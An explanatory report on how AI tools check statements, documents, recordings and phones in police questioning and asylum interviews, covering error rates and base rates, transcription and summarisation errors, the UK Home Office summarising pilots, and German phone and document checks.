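# AI checks on statements and documents in police questioning and asylum interviews: how they work, their legal effects and human review

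## What is being checked, and what an error rate means

Police forces and asylum authorities use software to check people's statements and documents. Some programs look for signs of forgery in a passport or read the contents of a phone. Others compare one statement with another, estimate from a speech recording where the speaker comes from, or transcribe and summarize an interview. Some products look for signs of lying in the face or voice. The output goes to an officer (a police officer or an asylum caseworker), who has to decide how much weight to give it. That should depend on the legal effect of the statement and on how often the program is wrong.

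### Two settings

In a criminal investigation, the police question suspects, witnesses and complainants. England and Wales have special rules for suspects. Police Professional's *Questioning of suspects* quotes the central one from the code of practice on police questioning: once officers have grounds to suspect someone, they must give a caution (a formal warning) before asking about the offence if the answers or silence may be used as evidence in court. The court may hear the recording itself, and the Home Office's *Interviewing suspects* (2025) tells the ministry's own criminal investigators to make recordings clear enough for this. According to the same guidance, a court can rule evidence inadmissible because of how investigators obtained it. A suspect's statement can therefore raise or remove suspicion during the investigation and later become evidence at trial. A witness's or complainant's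 statement can have the same effects for someone else.

*Directive (EU) 2016/343 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) requires the prosecution to prove guilt and gives the suspect the benefit of any doubt. The European Court of Human Rights' *Presumption of innocence* sets out the same principles under the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds the United Kingdom. The directive also gives suspects a right to silence, and authorities may not treat silence as evidence of the offence. A suspect in the EU can therefore decline to give a statement for a program to check, although the police may still use lawful compulsion to gather evidence that exists independently of the suspect's will.

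In an asylum case, by contrast, the applicant asks a state for protection against persecution or serious harm. The state's asylum office, which EU law calls the determining authority, interviews the applicant and decides the claim. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1348 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) assigns the interview to that authority's own staff and forbids the interviewer to wear a police or military uniform. However, *The personal interview in the asylum procedure* (2024), a fact sheet from the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), records a complaint by the Spanish organisation Fundación Cepaim that police officers without adequate training were conducting these interviews in Spain.

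The applicant's account is often the only evidence, and EUAA's *Practical Guide on Evidence and Risk Assessment* (2024) explains why. People who flee may have had no chance to collect papers, and trying to get them later can endanger relatives. Persecutors try not to leave traces. The authority cannot simply ask the country of origin, because that could reveal the asylum application to the alleged persecutor.

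An asylum applicant has no equivalent of a suspect's right to silence. The procedure regulation requires applicants to answer in person. If an applicant refuses to answer without justified cause, and the interview then yields too little information for a decision on the merits, the authority must treat the application as withdrawn.

Asylum applicants and the authority share the work of establishing the facts. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1347 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applicants must submit everything available to them that supports the application, and the authority must assess it, taking account of up-to-date information about the country of origin. *Directive 2011/95/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), which the 2024 regulation repeals, described the state as making its assessment "in cooperation with the applicant".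 Article 4 of the new regulation drops that phrase and puts more stress on the applicant's duty to cooperate, but the division of work is still recognisable.

Where no document or other evidence supports part of an account, the applicant can get the benefit of the doubt. The authority must then ask for no further evidence on that point. Four conditions apply:

- the applicant has made a genuine effort to substantiate the application;
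- the applicant has submitted all relevant material at hand and has satisfactorily explained what is missing;
- the statements are coherent and plausible and do not run counter to available information;
- the applicant has established general credibility, for which the time of applying also counts.

If software wrongly marks a suspect's alibi as false, the prosecution still has to prove the offence, though suspicion can do a good deal of damage before any trial. If software wrongly marks an asylum applicant's account as false, the mark bears directly on the third and fourth conditions. General credibility is the more exposed of the two because it concerns the applicant's conduct across the whole procedure. The EUAA guide lists submitting falsified documents among the things that count against it. Under the guide, caseworkers must consider what applicants have done, never their demeanour.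 An applicant could therefore lose the benefit of the doubt on events that no program examined because of a single wrong result on one document. Völkerrechtsblog's *AI and Asylum in the EU Legal Framework* (2025) similarly argues that an authority that relies too heavily on speech analysis may neglect the benefit of the doubt in exactly the cases where documents are missing.

### Authentic papers and true accounts

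Verification means testing a statement or document against something else, such as a register, a phone, an earlier statement or a statistical model. The result may bear on authenticity, reliability or credibility. Authenticity is whether a document, image or recording is what it appears to be and has not been altered. Reliability is broader, and means how far a piece of evidence can be trusted to show what someone offers it to show. The EUAA guide tells caseworkers to judge it by asking whether such a document exists, what it contains, who wrote it, whether it is an original or a copy, and what form it takes. A membership card from an underground organisation that has never issued cards fails the first of these tests, however well made it is. Credibility is whether the decision-maker accepts the person's account as true for the purpose of the decision.

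Whether a document is genuine is a separate question from whether the person's account is true. For example, a man may say he comes from a town under attack by a militia and hand over a birth certificate naming that town. If he grew up elsewhere and bribed a registry clerk to issue the certificate, a document check finds nothing wrong because the paper, stamp and signature are all genuine, but his account is false. If he did grow up there, but lost his papers on the way and bought a forged replacement because he believed nobody would listen to him without one, the check correctly reports a forgery even though his account is true.

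Both versions are plausible. According to the same guide, forgeries circulate in some countries alongside genuine documents obtained through corruption. It also tells caseworkers to ask the applicant about signs of alteration, since someone may have altered a document for a purpose unrelated to the asylum claim. Credible statements can be enough to establish a fact even when the accompanying document is not authentic. Conversely, in one of the guide's illustrative cases, a young woman's reliable passport can settle her nationality even though she describes her country vaguely and in ways that conflict with what the authority knows about it. Her answers were vague because women of her social class there spend most of their lives at home, which she never mentioned because it seemed obvious to her.

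A check on authenticity therefore answers a narrower question than the one the officer has to decide, even when the check is perfect.

### What reaches the officer, and when

AI checks produce a few kinds of output. A match is a finding that two things correspond, such as a face and a passport photograph. A flag marks a statement, document or person as doubtful. A score or probability expresses the result as a number, which becomes a flag once someone chooses a cut-off. A transcript or summary contains no finding, but the officer may well work from it instead of from what the person actually said.

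Officers can receive matches, flags and scores before the interview, and these shape their questions. The results may come from a document check, an extraction of phone data or an analysis of speech. Germany's asylum office has used a speech analysis program called DIAS since 2017. According to Völkerrechtsblog, it analyses the sounds in an applicant's speech and gives a probability for the country or region of origin. An officer who reads that figure before the interview can ask about it, but may also start the interview suspicious.

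Software can transcribe an interview while it is still going on. The EUAA fact sheet describes a Finnish study of speech-to-text software that would produce the minutes during the interview, so that the caseworker could clarify points with the applicant still in the room. Summaries and most comparisons between accounts come after the interview. Liontou's *The Use of AI Tools in Asylum Procedures. Quo Vadis?* mentions British trials of software that summarises interview transcripts, and a Dutch search tool that finds earlier applications made on similar grounds. Police, too, can compare statements only once they have at least two.

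EU asylum law gives applicants an opportunity to explain inconsistencies in their statements, and the interview is the natural place to do so. If an AI check raises a flag only after the interview, the officer has to contact the applicant again or interpret the flag alone.

### From error rates to wrong flags

Two figures describe how well a program separates false statements from true ones. Sensitivity is the share of false statements that it flags, and the false flag rate is the share of true statements that it flags. An officer who receives a flag needs to know how likely it is to be right. That depends on both figures and on the base rate, which is the share of all checked statements that are actually false.

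With *s* for sensitivity, *f* for the false flag rate and *b* for the base rate, all written as fractions:

share of flags that are right = (*s* × *b*) ÷ (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The top line counts the false statements that the program flags. The bottom line adds the true statements that it flags by mistake.

A hypothetical program flags 90% of false statements and 10% of true ones. The table shows its results for 1,000 statements when 10% of them are false and when 2% are.

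| | 10% false | 2% false |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | 100 | 20 |
| True statements | 900 | 980 |
| Right flags | 90 | 18 |
| Wrong flags | 90 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are right | 50% | about 16% |

In the first case, half of all flags are wrong. The program catches nearly every false statement, but it also flags a tenth of the true ones, and there are nine times as many of those. In the second case, with the same program, about 84% of the flags fall on people who told the truth.

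A vendor could also truthfully advertise this program as 90% accurate in both cases, because it sorts 900 of the 1,000 statements correctly each time. But with a base rate of 2%, a program that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate, so a single accuracy figure is close to useless here. If sensitivity stayed the same, the false flag rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.8% for half of the flags to be right at the lower base rate.

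The program flags 90% of false statements and 10% of true ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that a statement is false by nine. If 10% of statements are false, those odds start at 1 to 9 and a flag makes them even. If 2% are false, they start at 1 to 49 and a flag raises them to 9 to 49. An officer would be wrong to ignore the flag in either case, but at the 2% base rate a flagged statement is still much more likely to be true than false.

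The choice of whom to check therefore matters about as much as the choice of program. Liontou notes that experts typically analyse an applicant's language when there are doubts or inconsistencies about the applicant's origin, or when reliable identity documents are missing. If the doubts are well founded, the base rate in that group is higher than among all applicants, and a larger share of the flags will be right. Running the same test on everybody lowers that share. Missing documents are a weaker reason to select someone, because many truthful applicants have none.

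A second program helps only if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If it also has the same error rates, two flags together at the 2% base rate are right about 62% of the time. If the same problem causes both programs to err, such as an interpreter's mistake that makes a true account look contradictory, the second flag adds little or nothing.

Error rates also depend on the cut-off, the score above which a statement is flagged as false. Lowering it catches more false statements but wrongly flags more true ones, so an error rate means little unless the vendor or authority states the cut-off used.

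### Why the true rates are seldom known

Measuring any of these quantities requires a set of statements and an independent record of which ones were true. For asylum claims that record seldom exists, for the same reasons that applicants lack proof. Persecutors hide or misrepresent what they did, and often no journalist or international body had access to the region. The EUAA guide states that caseworkers may not always be able to "establish the truth" and should instead consider whether they can reasonably accept a fact as credible.

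Past decisions are plentiful, but testing a program against them measures how often it agrees with earlier officers, including when those officers were wrong. Refusals are an especially poor measure of how many statements were false, because an authority can believe an entire account and still refuse protection if it sees no sufficient risk on return. For the same reason, the share of applications that succeed is no guide to the base rate of false statements. EU law speeds up the examination of applications from nationalities with a recognition rate of 20% or lower, but a 20% recognition rate does not mean that the other 80% of applicants lied. Appeals correct some mistakes, but mostly wrongful refusals, because people who received protection on a false account have no reason to appeal.

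Criminal verdicts have a similar weakness. Because doubt benefits the accused, an acquittal may mean only that the prosecution did not prove its case, so it does not establish whether the suspect's statement was true. A conviction establishes the offence, but not which of the statements in the interview were true. Many investigations end before a court examines the statements. Police sometimes find a camera recording or payment record that settles a particular point, but cases with such records may differ from those where officers most want help.

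Checks on documents are easier to test than checks on accounts. A laboratory can collect passports of known origin, add its own forgeries, and count the errors. The result applies only to the kinds of document in the collection. In practice, copies may be poor, specimens may be missing, and some countries have several versions of the same certificate in circulation. A false flag rate measured on clean modern passports is little guide to how often a check would wrongly flag documents in these conditions.

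## Transcripts, translations and summaries of the interview

The written record of an interview is easier to test than the account in it. If the authority keeps a recording, anyone who speaks the language can compare the transcript with it and count the mistakes, without knowing whether the person told the truth. Later checks depend on this record. Software that compares two interviews works from their transcripts, and an officer who reads the file months later also relies largely on the written record.

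Suppose a woman says in her first interview that she did not attend a demonstration, but the transcript omits the word "not". In her second interview she says again that she stayed at home. Her account has not changed, but the two transcripts conflict, and a program that reports this is working correctly. The officer cannot tell from the file that the error is in the first transcript, and may decide that her statements are incoherent. She may then lose the benefit of the doubt.

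An account can go through speech recognition, translation and summarising before an officer reads it, and small error rates add up. If an account has 40 details that matter, such as names, dates and places, and each of the three steps garbles 1% of them at random, the chance that at least one comes out wrong is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70%. Real errors are not random, since unusual names go wrong far more often than common words, but a record can be 99% accurate at every step and still contain a false contradiction.

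### From speech to text

Speech recognition software cuts a recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures the strength of each frequency in each slice. A neural network trained on many hours of transcribed speech turns these measurements into words. Most current systems produce the text piece by piece, and the probability of each piece depends on both the sound and the text so far. When the sound is faint or unfamiliar, the earlier text has more influence, so the output is more likely to be whatever usually follows that text.

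This explains most of the typical errors. The software can replace the name of a small village with a common word that sounds similar. It can drop a short, unstressed word such as "not" and leave a sentence that still reads well. During a long pause or a burst of noise, it can produce a fluent phrase that nobody spoke. These errors tend to get worse for people whose accent or language was rare in the training recordings, including many asylum applicants.

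Transcription errors in police interviews can also turn an officer's claim into a suspect's admission. If an officer says "you were in the car" and the suspect repeats "I was in the car?" in disbelief, a transcript without the question mark reads as an admission. The same happens if the software assigns the officer's sentence to the suspect.

Developers usually measure accuracy by the word error rate:

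word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

The formula gives every word the same weight. In an interview of 10,000 words, a rate of 5% means about 500 errors, and most of them may be harmless. Losing one "not" can reverse the meaning of an answer, but it adds only 0.01 of a percentage point to the rate. An average can also hide large differences between speakers. If all speakers talk for equally long, and nine in ten have a rate of 4% while the tenth has a rate of 20%, the average is 5.6%. An authority that buys such software therefore needs separate figures for the languages and accents in its interviews, and a separate count of errors in names, dates and negations.

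If the police recorded the interview, a lawyer who doubts the transcript can check it against the recording. But a fluent transcript gives readers little reason to doubt it.

As of April 2026, the Home Office, which decides asylum claims in the United Kingdom, did not use AI to transcribe asylum interviews, according to a written answer to Parliament by the minister then responsible (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). The Home Office's summarising tool works from existing transcripts, so any mistake by the interpreter or typist is already in the text it summarises.

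### From one language to another

A translation program converts a sentence into a set of numbers that represent its words in context, then generates the translation word by word. It learns to do this from existing text, which is far more plentiful in English than in most other languages. Aliya Bhatia and Gabe Nicholas of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American think-tank, told the Thomson Reuters Foundation in a 2023 story carried by TRT World that a model can end up handling other languages through English. Details that English does not express in the same way may get lost.

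Persian and Turkish use one word for both "he" and "she", so a translation program has to choose between them from context. If it chooses wrongly, the applicant's sister can become "he" halfway through the account. Translated dates can also mislead. The Afghan solar year 1400 began in March 2021, so its winter ran from December 2021 to March 2022. If a translation gives "winter 1400" as "winter 2021", a reader may take this to mean January 2021, before the Taliban took Kabul that August, so a true account of arrest under Taliban rule would look impossible.

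Ariel Koren, the founder of the translators' collective Respond Crisis Translation, described errors of this sort in American asylum papers, including names translated as months of the year. One of the collective's translators estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on. This can't serve as a general error rate, because it is one person's estimate and the cases had reached a group that repairs bad translations.

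The same story describes a Brazilian man who could not read and filled in his asylum papers in detention by speaking into a translation app on a tablet. The form sent to the court had the wrong city and state, and some sentences were in reverse order. His translator, Samara Zuza, believes these errors led to the rejection of his first attempts to get released. He could not notice them because he spoke only Portuguese. With a human interpreter in the room, either side can at least ask about an answer that makes no sense.

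The translation company Multilingual Connections also tried machine translation on extracts from law enforcement interviews. Its production director, Katie Baumann, said that much of the output was nonsense and that using it would save no time. She reported continuing problems with Turkish and Japanese text and with automatic transcripts of noisy recordings. These tests are from 2023 or earlier, and translation software has improved a lot since. The shortage of training text for smaller languages is a more lasting problem, as is the difficulty of catching errors when neither the officer nor the applicant can read both versions.

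### From fifty pages to a summary

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. To summarise an interview, the software gives the model the transcript and written instructions, known as a prompt. The model then generates the summary one piece at a time, based on the transcript, the prompt and the summary so far. The software does not compare the finished sentences with the transcript unless the developers add a separate check.

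Summaries can therefore contain invented facts, but subtler changes cause just as much trouble for the person questioned. For example, if a summary shortens "I think it was in May" to "in May", the applicant seems to contradict herself when she later says June. A summary can also merge two beatings that happened a year apart into one, or report that a suspect admitted pushing someone when the suspect's words were "maybe I pushed him, I don't remember".

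A summary has to omit most of an asylum transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more. Say an applicant mentions on page 31 that the police once arrested her uncle, and the summary leaves it out. If she brings up the uncle again on appeal, an officer who knows the case from the summary may think she has just added him. Choosing what to leave out also involves judging what is relevant, which has some bearing on whether the EU's AI Act treats a summarising tool as high-risk.

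### The Home Office pilots

The Home Office has given its caseworkers two tools that run on a language model. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) turns an interview transcript into a short summary. Asylum Policy Search (APS) has a chat window where caseworkers ask about conditions in a country and get a summary of the Home Office's own country information. Both use GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), a report on a six-month investigation by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, so the error rates of these two tools do not represent summarising software in general.

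An APS error can do as much harm as an error about the interview. If APS leaves out a paragraph about militia checkpoints, a true account of such a checkpoint may look implausible.

Caseworkers tried both tools in 2024, and the results are in the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The Home Office ran the two pilots in different units, which it chose because they were available.

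| | ACS | APS |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Survey replies used | 26 | 39 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

ACS cut the time caseworkers spent reviewing a transcript by 32%, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49. Of the 37 minutes APS saved, about 12 came before the interview and 25 while caseworkers wrote the decision. Caseworkers logged all these times themselves.

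Technical specialists read every ACS summary before any caseworker saw it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. The Home Office then sampled decisions from both groups, and a similar share of each passed its quality review. It concluded that ACS had not affected the quality of decisions.

That conclusion holds only for summaries that a specialist had already approved. The pilot did not test how getting one of the bad 9% affects a caseworker's decision, which is what matters in everyday use. The Home Office acknowledged that the pilot was also too small to test fully for different effects on different groups of applicants.

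The best-known survey result is that 23% of ACS users were not fully confident in the summaries, which matches six of the 26 people whose replies the Home Office used. These 26 were not a random sample of caseworkers, because more than half of the first test group did not answer. Even if they had been, the true share could be anywhere from about 11% to 42%. In the second phase only six of 45 people replied, and the Home Office left those replies out. Of the 26, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information.

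The evaluation gives no figure for APS equivalent to the 9%. It relies on users' opinions. Of these users, 79% were confident that the tool represented the country information accurately, 5% were not, and 54% said they would go on using it. Users can judge whether a tool is convenient, but they are less able to judge its accuracy unless they also read the full country report, as the Home Office expects them to.

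Interviewers also asked 11 ACS users about over-reliance, and none thought the summary had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, since people are often unaware of what has influenced them.

The evaluation recommended fixing the known limitations before a full rollout, monitoring closely at the start and evaluating fully afterwards. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* reported that Tim Squirrell, head of strategy at the campaign group Foxglove, called for a halt to the rollout until the government explained how it would deal with the errors.

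### Failures after the rollout

All asylum caseworkers have had APS since July 2025. ACS became operational on 27 April 2026, according to Norris. A week earlier, Norris had answered a question in Parliament about error rates by citing the 9% and 23% figures from the pilot.

Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries from live cases. Of these, 22% failed the first review, according to Open Rights Group's full report, as quoted in the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) gives the counts as 45 failures and 139 passes, which leaves 19 summaries without an explained result. If the specialists never scored those 19, the failure rate is about 24% (45 of 184).

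If the 203 summaries were picked at random, the 95% range for the true failure rate is roughly 17% to 28%. If they were picked because the cases were difficult or caseworkers had complained about them, the rate among all summaries could be lower.

Summaries that fail or are flagged go to a second review, and 30 of the 56 sent there failed it. Open Rights Group divides those 30 by the full 203 and gets 15%, with a range of about 11% to 20% on the same assumption. The 15% is the better estimate if the second reviewers corrected marks that were too strict, and the 22% is better if they were merely more lenient.

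Both figures are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the tests were different. In the pilot, a summary failed if it was inaccurate or missing information. Since the rollout, according to a Home Office disclosure that Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if specialists find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it a score of 2 or below for consistency, meaning factual agreement with the interview. Relevance, another of the marking form's five criteria, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a summary cannot fail because of a poor relevance score.

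The newer test is therefore more lenient on omissions, although a specialist might still call a summary useless if it leaves out the central event. It is stricter in another way, because an accurate summary can fail for being unhelpful. The results can't be compared precisely with the pilot's. But if the sample was fair, a failure rate above a tenth is likely on either count. The test that produced this rate can also pass a summary with a serious omission.

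Open Rights Group also objects that the specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries. Strictly, this is a share of all cases, which average 17,515 a month, or about 70,000 in four months. The Home Office has not disclosed how many of them had a summary. The small share matters little for estimating the error rate, because a random sample of 203 is almost as informative about 70,000 summaries as about 7,000. But it is a serious problem for applicants, because the specialists will miss nearly all the faulty summaries. If 220 of every 1,000 summaries are faulty and specialists check three of the 1,000, they will on average find fewer than one of the 220.

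Caseworkers can report bad summaries to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. However, they may notice few of the bad summaries they read. In the pilot, the summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact came from, because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple. A caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search the whole transcript for its source, and some said this cancelled out much of the time saved. Page references would make checking much easier, but they would not show what the summary had left out.

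In April, Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing APS. By August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped. Alsherif, who works on migrants' digital rights at Open Rights Group, has proposed that the Independent Advisory Group on Country Information should examine the use of AI to summarise this kind of material.

### The Home Office's reply and the legal opinion

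The Home Office's main answer to its critics is that a person makes every decision. Newswav's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful* quotes a spokesperson saying that "AI will not decide asylum claims" and that trained officials will. Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide, and regular quality checks assess whether they have considered every document. On this view, a faulty summary does little harm because the caseworker will see the transcript anyway.

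Illingworth replies that the 23 minutes saved were time spent reviewing the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. That goes a little too far, because a caseworker who already knows the outline of a claim can read the same pages faster, and users in the pilot did describe the summary as a refresher. But the evaluation measured how long people spent, not how much they read, so it cannot rule out that they skipped parts of the transcript. The quality checks do not settle this either. They cover whether the caseworker considered the documents, and nobody has to check whether the summary was accurate.

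It is also unclear whether the tools have made the system faster. Open Rights Group found that initial decisions since April 2026 averaged about 42% fewer per month than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. Staffing or the mix of cases could explain both changes, so ACS may not have caused them. Still, they show that saving 23 minutes per case in a pilot need not lead to quicker decisions.

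The lawfulness of the tools is disputed too. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), by the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, appeared in March, before ACS went into general use. The barristers stress that both tools write new text rather than just indexing the sources, and so filter what the decision-maker sees. They conclude that not telling applicants about the use of AI is likely to be procedurally unfair and therefore unlawful. They see a possible breach of data protection law if a summary gets an applicant's personal data wrong and the applicant has no chance to correct it. The tools may also fall short of the public sector equality duty, which requires British authorities to consider how their actions affect groups such as ethnic minorities and disabled people.

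The Home Office maintains that its equality assessments show compliance with that duty. Norris said in April 2026 that the department was updating the assessments and would publish them once ACS was fully operational. Turley confirmed in August that the Home Office does not specifically tell applicants that it has used AI to consider their claims.

The opinion is an argument by lawyers for a client that wants the tools suspended, and it does not bind a court. The point about fairness is still strong, because the applicant is the person most likely to notice that a summary has left something out. An applicant who does not know the summary exists cannot ask to see it, and a refusal letter may not show that the caseworker relied on it.

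## Checks on documents, recordings and phones

Officers can compare a person's account with evidence from outside the interview, such as a passport, a video or a phone. The checks on this evidence differ widely in how much they can prove. A digital signature proves the most because it is practically impossible to forge, while a list of phone calls proves the least because someone else may have made them.

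### The chip in a passport

Most modern passports have a chip that stores the holder's name, date of birth, nationality and photograph. The reading device uses details printed on the passport to unlock the chip, and then verifies the data in several steps:

1. When the issuing state made the passport, it computed a short code, called a hash, from each block of data and stored the list of hashes on the chip. The device computes the hashes again and compares them with the list.
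2. The state also signed the list with a secret key. The device verifies that signature with the matching public key, which comes in a certificate.
3. The device checks that the certificate really belongs to the issuing state, using a master certificate that the authority obtained from a trusted source.
4. On many passports, the device also sends the chip a random number. Only a chip with a second secret key, which nobody can read out, can return the right answer. This exposes a copied chip.

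Changing one letter of the name or one pixel of the photograph changes the hash, and a forger without the state's key cannot sign a new list of hashes. A valid signature therefore proves that the data are exactly what the state signed. The officer does not have to interpret a score or choose a cut-off.

The proof covers only the data, so a corruptly issued passport can still pass. The person presenting a passport may not be its owner, so the officer or a face-matching program still has to compare the photograph with the person, and either can make a mistake.

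Sometimes the device cannot finish the check because the chip is broken or the authority lacks the issuing state's master certificate. A genuine chip can also fail the check because the issuing state made a mistake. An officer who treats "could not verify" as "forged" may therefore accuse someone whose document is genuine.

### Image models for everything else

Birth certificates, court summonses, party cards and older identity cards usually have no chip, so software examines an image of them instead. A scanner photographs the document in ordinary, ultraviolet and infrared light, because some inks glow or disappear outside visible light. The software lines the image up with a genuine specimen and looks for differences.

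A replaced photograph may have a faint edge around it, or a dot pattern from a different kind of printer. The ink of an altered date may look right but react differently to infrared light. Nobody signs twice in exactly the same way, so if the signatures on two certificates match exactly, someone probably copied one of them, although some offices legitimately use a printed or stamped signature.

Many newer programs use a neural network trained on genuine and forged documents instead of a fixed list of features. The network outputs a score, so unlike the signature check it needs a cut-off. Worn lamination, a poor scan or an unfamiliar print run can push a genuine document's score over the cut-off. The Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence in Migration, Asylum and Border Management* (2026), a discussion paper for member states, mentions that authorities in some states are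 testing AI tools to verify identity and travel documents.

German figures show how much the reliability of such a flag depends on the share of forgeries among the documents checked. The Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF), Germany's asylum office, checked 162,756 documents in 2025 and objected to 2.5% of them, according to the federal government's answer to a parliamentary question (Bundesregierung, *Ergänzende Informationen zur Asylstatistik für das Jahr 2025*, 2026). The last column below is hypothetical. It assumes an image model that flags 90% of forgeries and 5% of genuine documents, and uses the BAMF's objection rate as the share of documents that are forged.

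| Country of origin | Documents checked | Objections | Share | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 42,766 | 2,357 | 5.5% | 51% |
| Syria | 39,609 | 1,064 | 2.7% | 33% |
| Turkey | 13,463 | 234 | 1.7% | 24% |
| Iran | 4,302 | 26 | 0.6% | 10% |
| All countries | 162,756 | 4,149 | 2.5% | 32% |

With the same model and cut-off, about half of the flags on Afghan documents would be correct, compared with a tenth of those on Iranian documents. An officer who sees only the word "flagged" cannot tell how likely the flag is to be correct.

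The members of parliament had asked for the share of forged or altered documents, but the government's table gives only the BAMF's objections. The rate of objections only approximates the true share of forgeries, because the BAMF will have missed some good forgeries and may have objected to some genuine papers.

### Recordings and images offered as evidence

An officer may need to know whether a file is genuine, such as a suspect's video that places him in another town or an asylum applicant's photograph of her burnt-out house. Researchers at the University of Münster argue that realistic fakes create a need for AI that can detect AI-generated material in criminal proceedings, but that the courts still lack settled criteria for how reliable and verifiable such a detector must be. In *The EU AI Act and Criminal Justice*, Solarczyk Krausová lists the detection of deepfakes (realistic fake recordings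 made with AI) among the police uses of image software.

If the police compute a cryptographic hash when they receive a file, anyone can later confirm that the file has not changed since. Some cameras and editing programs also add a cryptographic signature to their images. But most recordings that people bring to an interview have no signature, and the lack of one is not evidence of forgery.

Detectors look for traces of editing or artificial generation. Every camera sensor has tiny irregularities that leave a faint pattern in its pictures, and a pasted-in area may lack that pattern. Saving an image compresses it, so an edited part may have been compressed a different number of times from the rest. In video, a program can compare lip movements with the sound. Neural networks are trained on many real and fake files to detect less obvious regularities, such as the fine patterns that an image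 generator leaves when it enlarges a picture, or the way a synthetic voice handles high frequencies.

A network trained this way learns to recognise the traces left by the generators in its training set. A newer generator may leave different traces or hardly any, so the network may miss its fakes. It can also flag genuine files as fake. Messaging apps shrink and recompress what people send, which removes some traces and adds others, and many phones now use AI to sharpen every photograph they take. A vendor might choose a cut-off at which the detector flags 1% of genuine videos in the laboratory. If forwarding raises the scores of genuine videos, the same cut-off might flag 10% of them in practice.

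*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested deepfake detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that circulated in 2024. The material came from social media and from users of a detection website. The study measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine file. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than in older tests, a fall large enough to reduce an almost perfect detector to about the level of guessing.

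Commercial detectors did better, as did open-source ones that the researchers retrained on some of the new material, but neither matched human forensic analysts. Generators and detectors have both changed since 2024, so these numbers don't describe any current product. Still, given these results, a vendor's accuracy figure is nearly useless unless the test files resemble the ones officers receive, including files that have been forwarded several times.

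Even a correct result from a detector can mislead. Trimming a clip or adding subtitles alters it without making its content false. A genuine video of a burning house may show a different house from the one the applicant describes, in a different year. The detector cannot detect this, so the officer has to ask who filmed the video, when, and how the applicant got it.

### How software reads a phone

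To analyse a phone, an officer first connects it, unlocked, to a computer. Software then copies whatever data it can reach, which may include contacts, call lists, messages, photographs and app data. It puts the data into tables with a time and source for each entry. Country codes show where calls went, and the countries are then ranked by how often their codes appear.

A program identifies a message's language by comparing its short letter sequences with those common in known languages. The method works well on long messages but less well on very short ones and on Arabic or Persian typed in Latin letters. Written Dari, which many Afghans use, is so close to the Persian of Iran that a result of "Persian" does little to distinguish an Afghan from an Iranian.

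Location data come from map searches, wireless networks, account logins and the coordinates stored in photographs. Sorted by time, the points form a route that an officer can compare with the places and dates the person gave. Some points will be wrong. A photograph may have come from a friend and still carry the friend's coordinates, and software that hides a user's internet address can make a login appear to come from another country.

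All this describes the phone. To say anything about the person, the officer has to assume that the person was the one using it.

Suppose an Eritrean woman loses her phone on the way and buys a used one in Tripoli. The previous owner, a Nigerian, never deleted his data. He had made 400 calls, 360 of them to Nigeria, and she makes 100, 90 of them to Eritrea. A report that counts all 500 calls shows 72% to Nigeria and 18% to Eritrea. Most of the messages are in English, and most of the contacts are Nigerian. These look like three separate findings against her claim to be Eritrean, but all three result from the previous owner's data. If the officer asks when she bought the phone and counts only the calls after that date, Eritrea's share rises to 90%.

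A shared phone can distort a route in the same way. For example, a father takes the family's only phone to Istanbul in March, and his wife follows from Herat in May. When she later hands in the phone as hers, its data appear to show her in Turkey two months before she says she left Afghanistan. A borrowed phone may contain almost nothing of the borrower's own history. It can just as easily appear to confirm a false claim, for example if the lender comes from the country that the borrower falsely claims to come from.

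### Phones at the BAMF

Since 2017, German law has allowed the BAMF to demand phones from asylum applicants who lack a valid passport or substitute document. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2021), a German civil rights organisation, says the law's only purpose is to establish identity and nationality. On that reading, the BAMF may not use phone data to check an applicant's route or reasons for fleeing, although the software could produce a route.

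*Voraussetzungen der Auswertung digitaler Datenträger im Asylverfahren* (2023), a judgment of Germany's Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht), describes one such check. A woman applied for asylum in May 2019 and said that she was Afghan and had lived in Iran for about ten years. She unlocked her phone for the BAMF, and a special computer read it in her presence in less than an hour. The software produced a report and stored it in what the BAMF calls a data vault. The report showed the countries she had most often exchanged calls and messages with, the languages she used and her contacts' countries.

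For somebody with her history, a correct report might well list many Iranian phone numbers. This would fit her account, but a caseworker who looked only at the ranking of countries could take it as a sign that she was Iranian.

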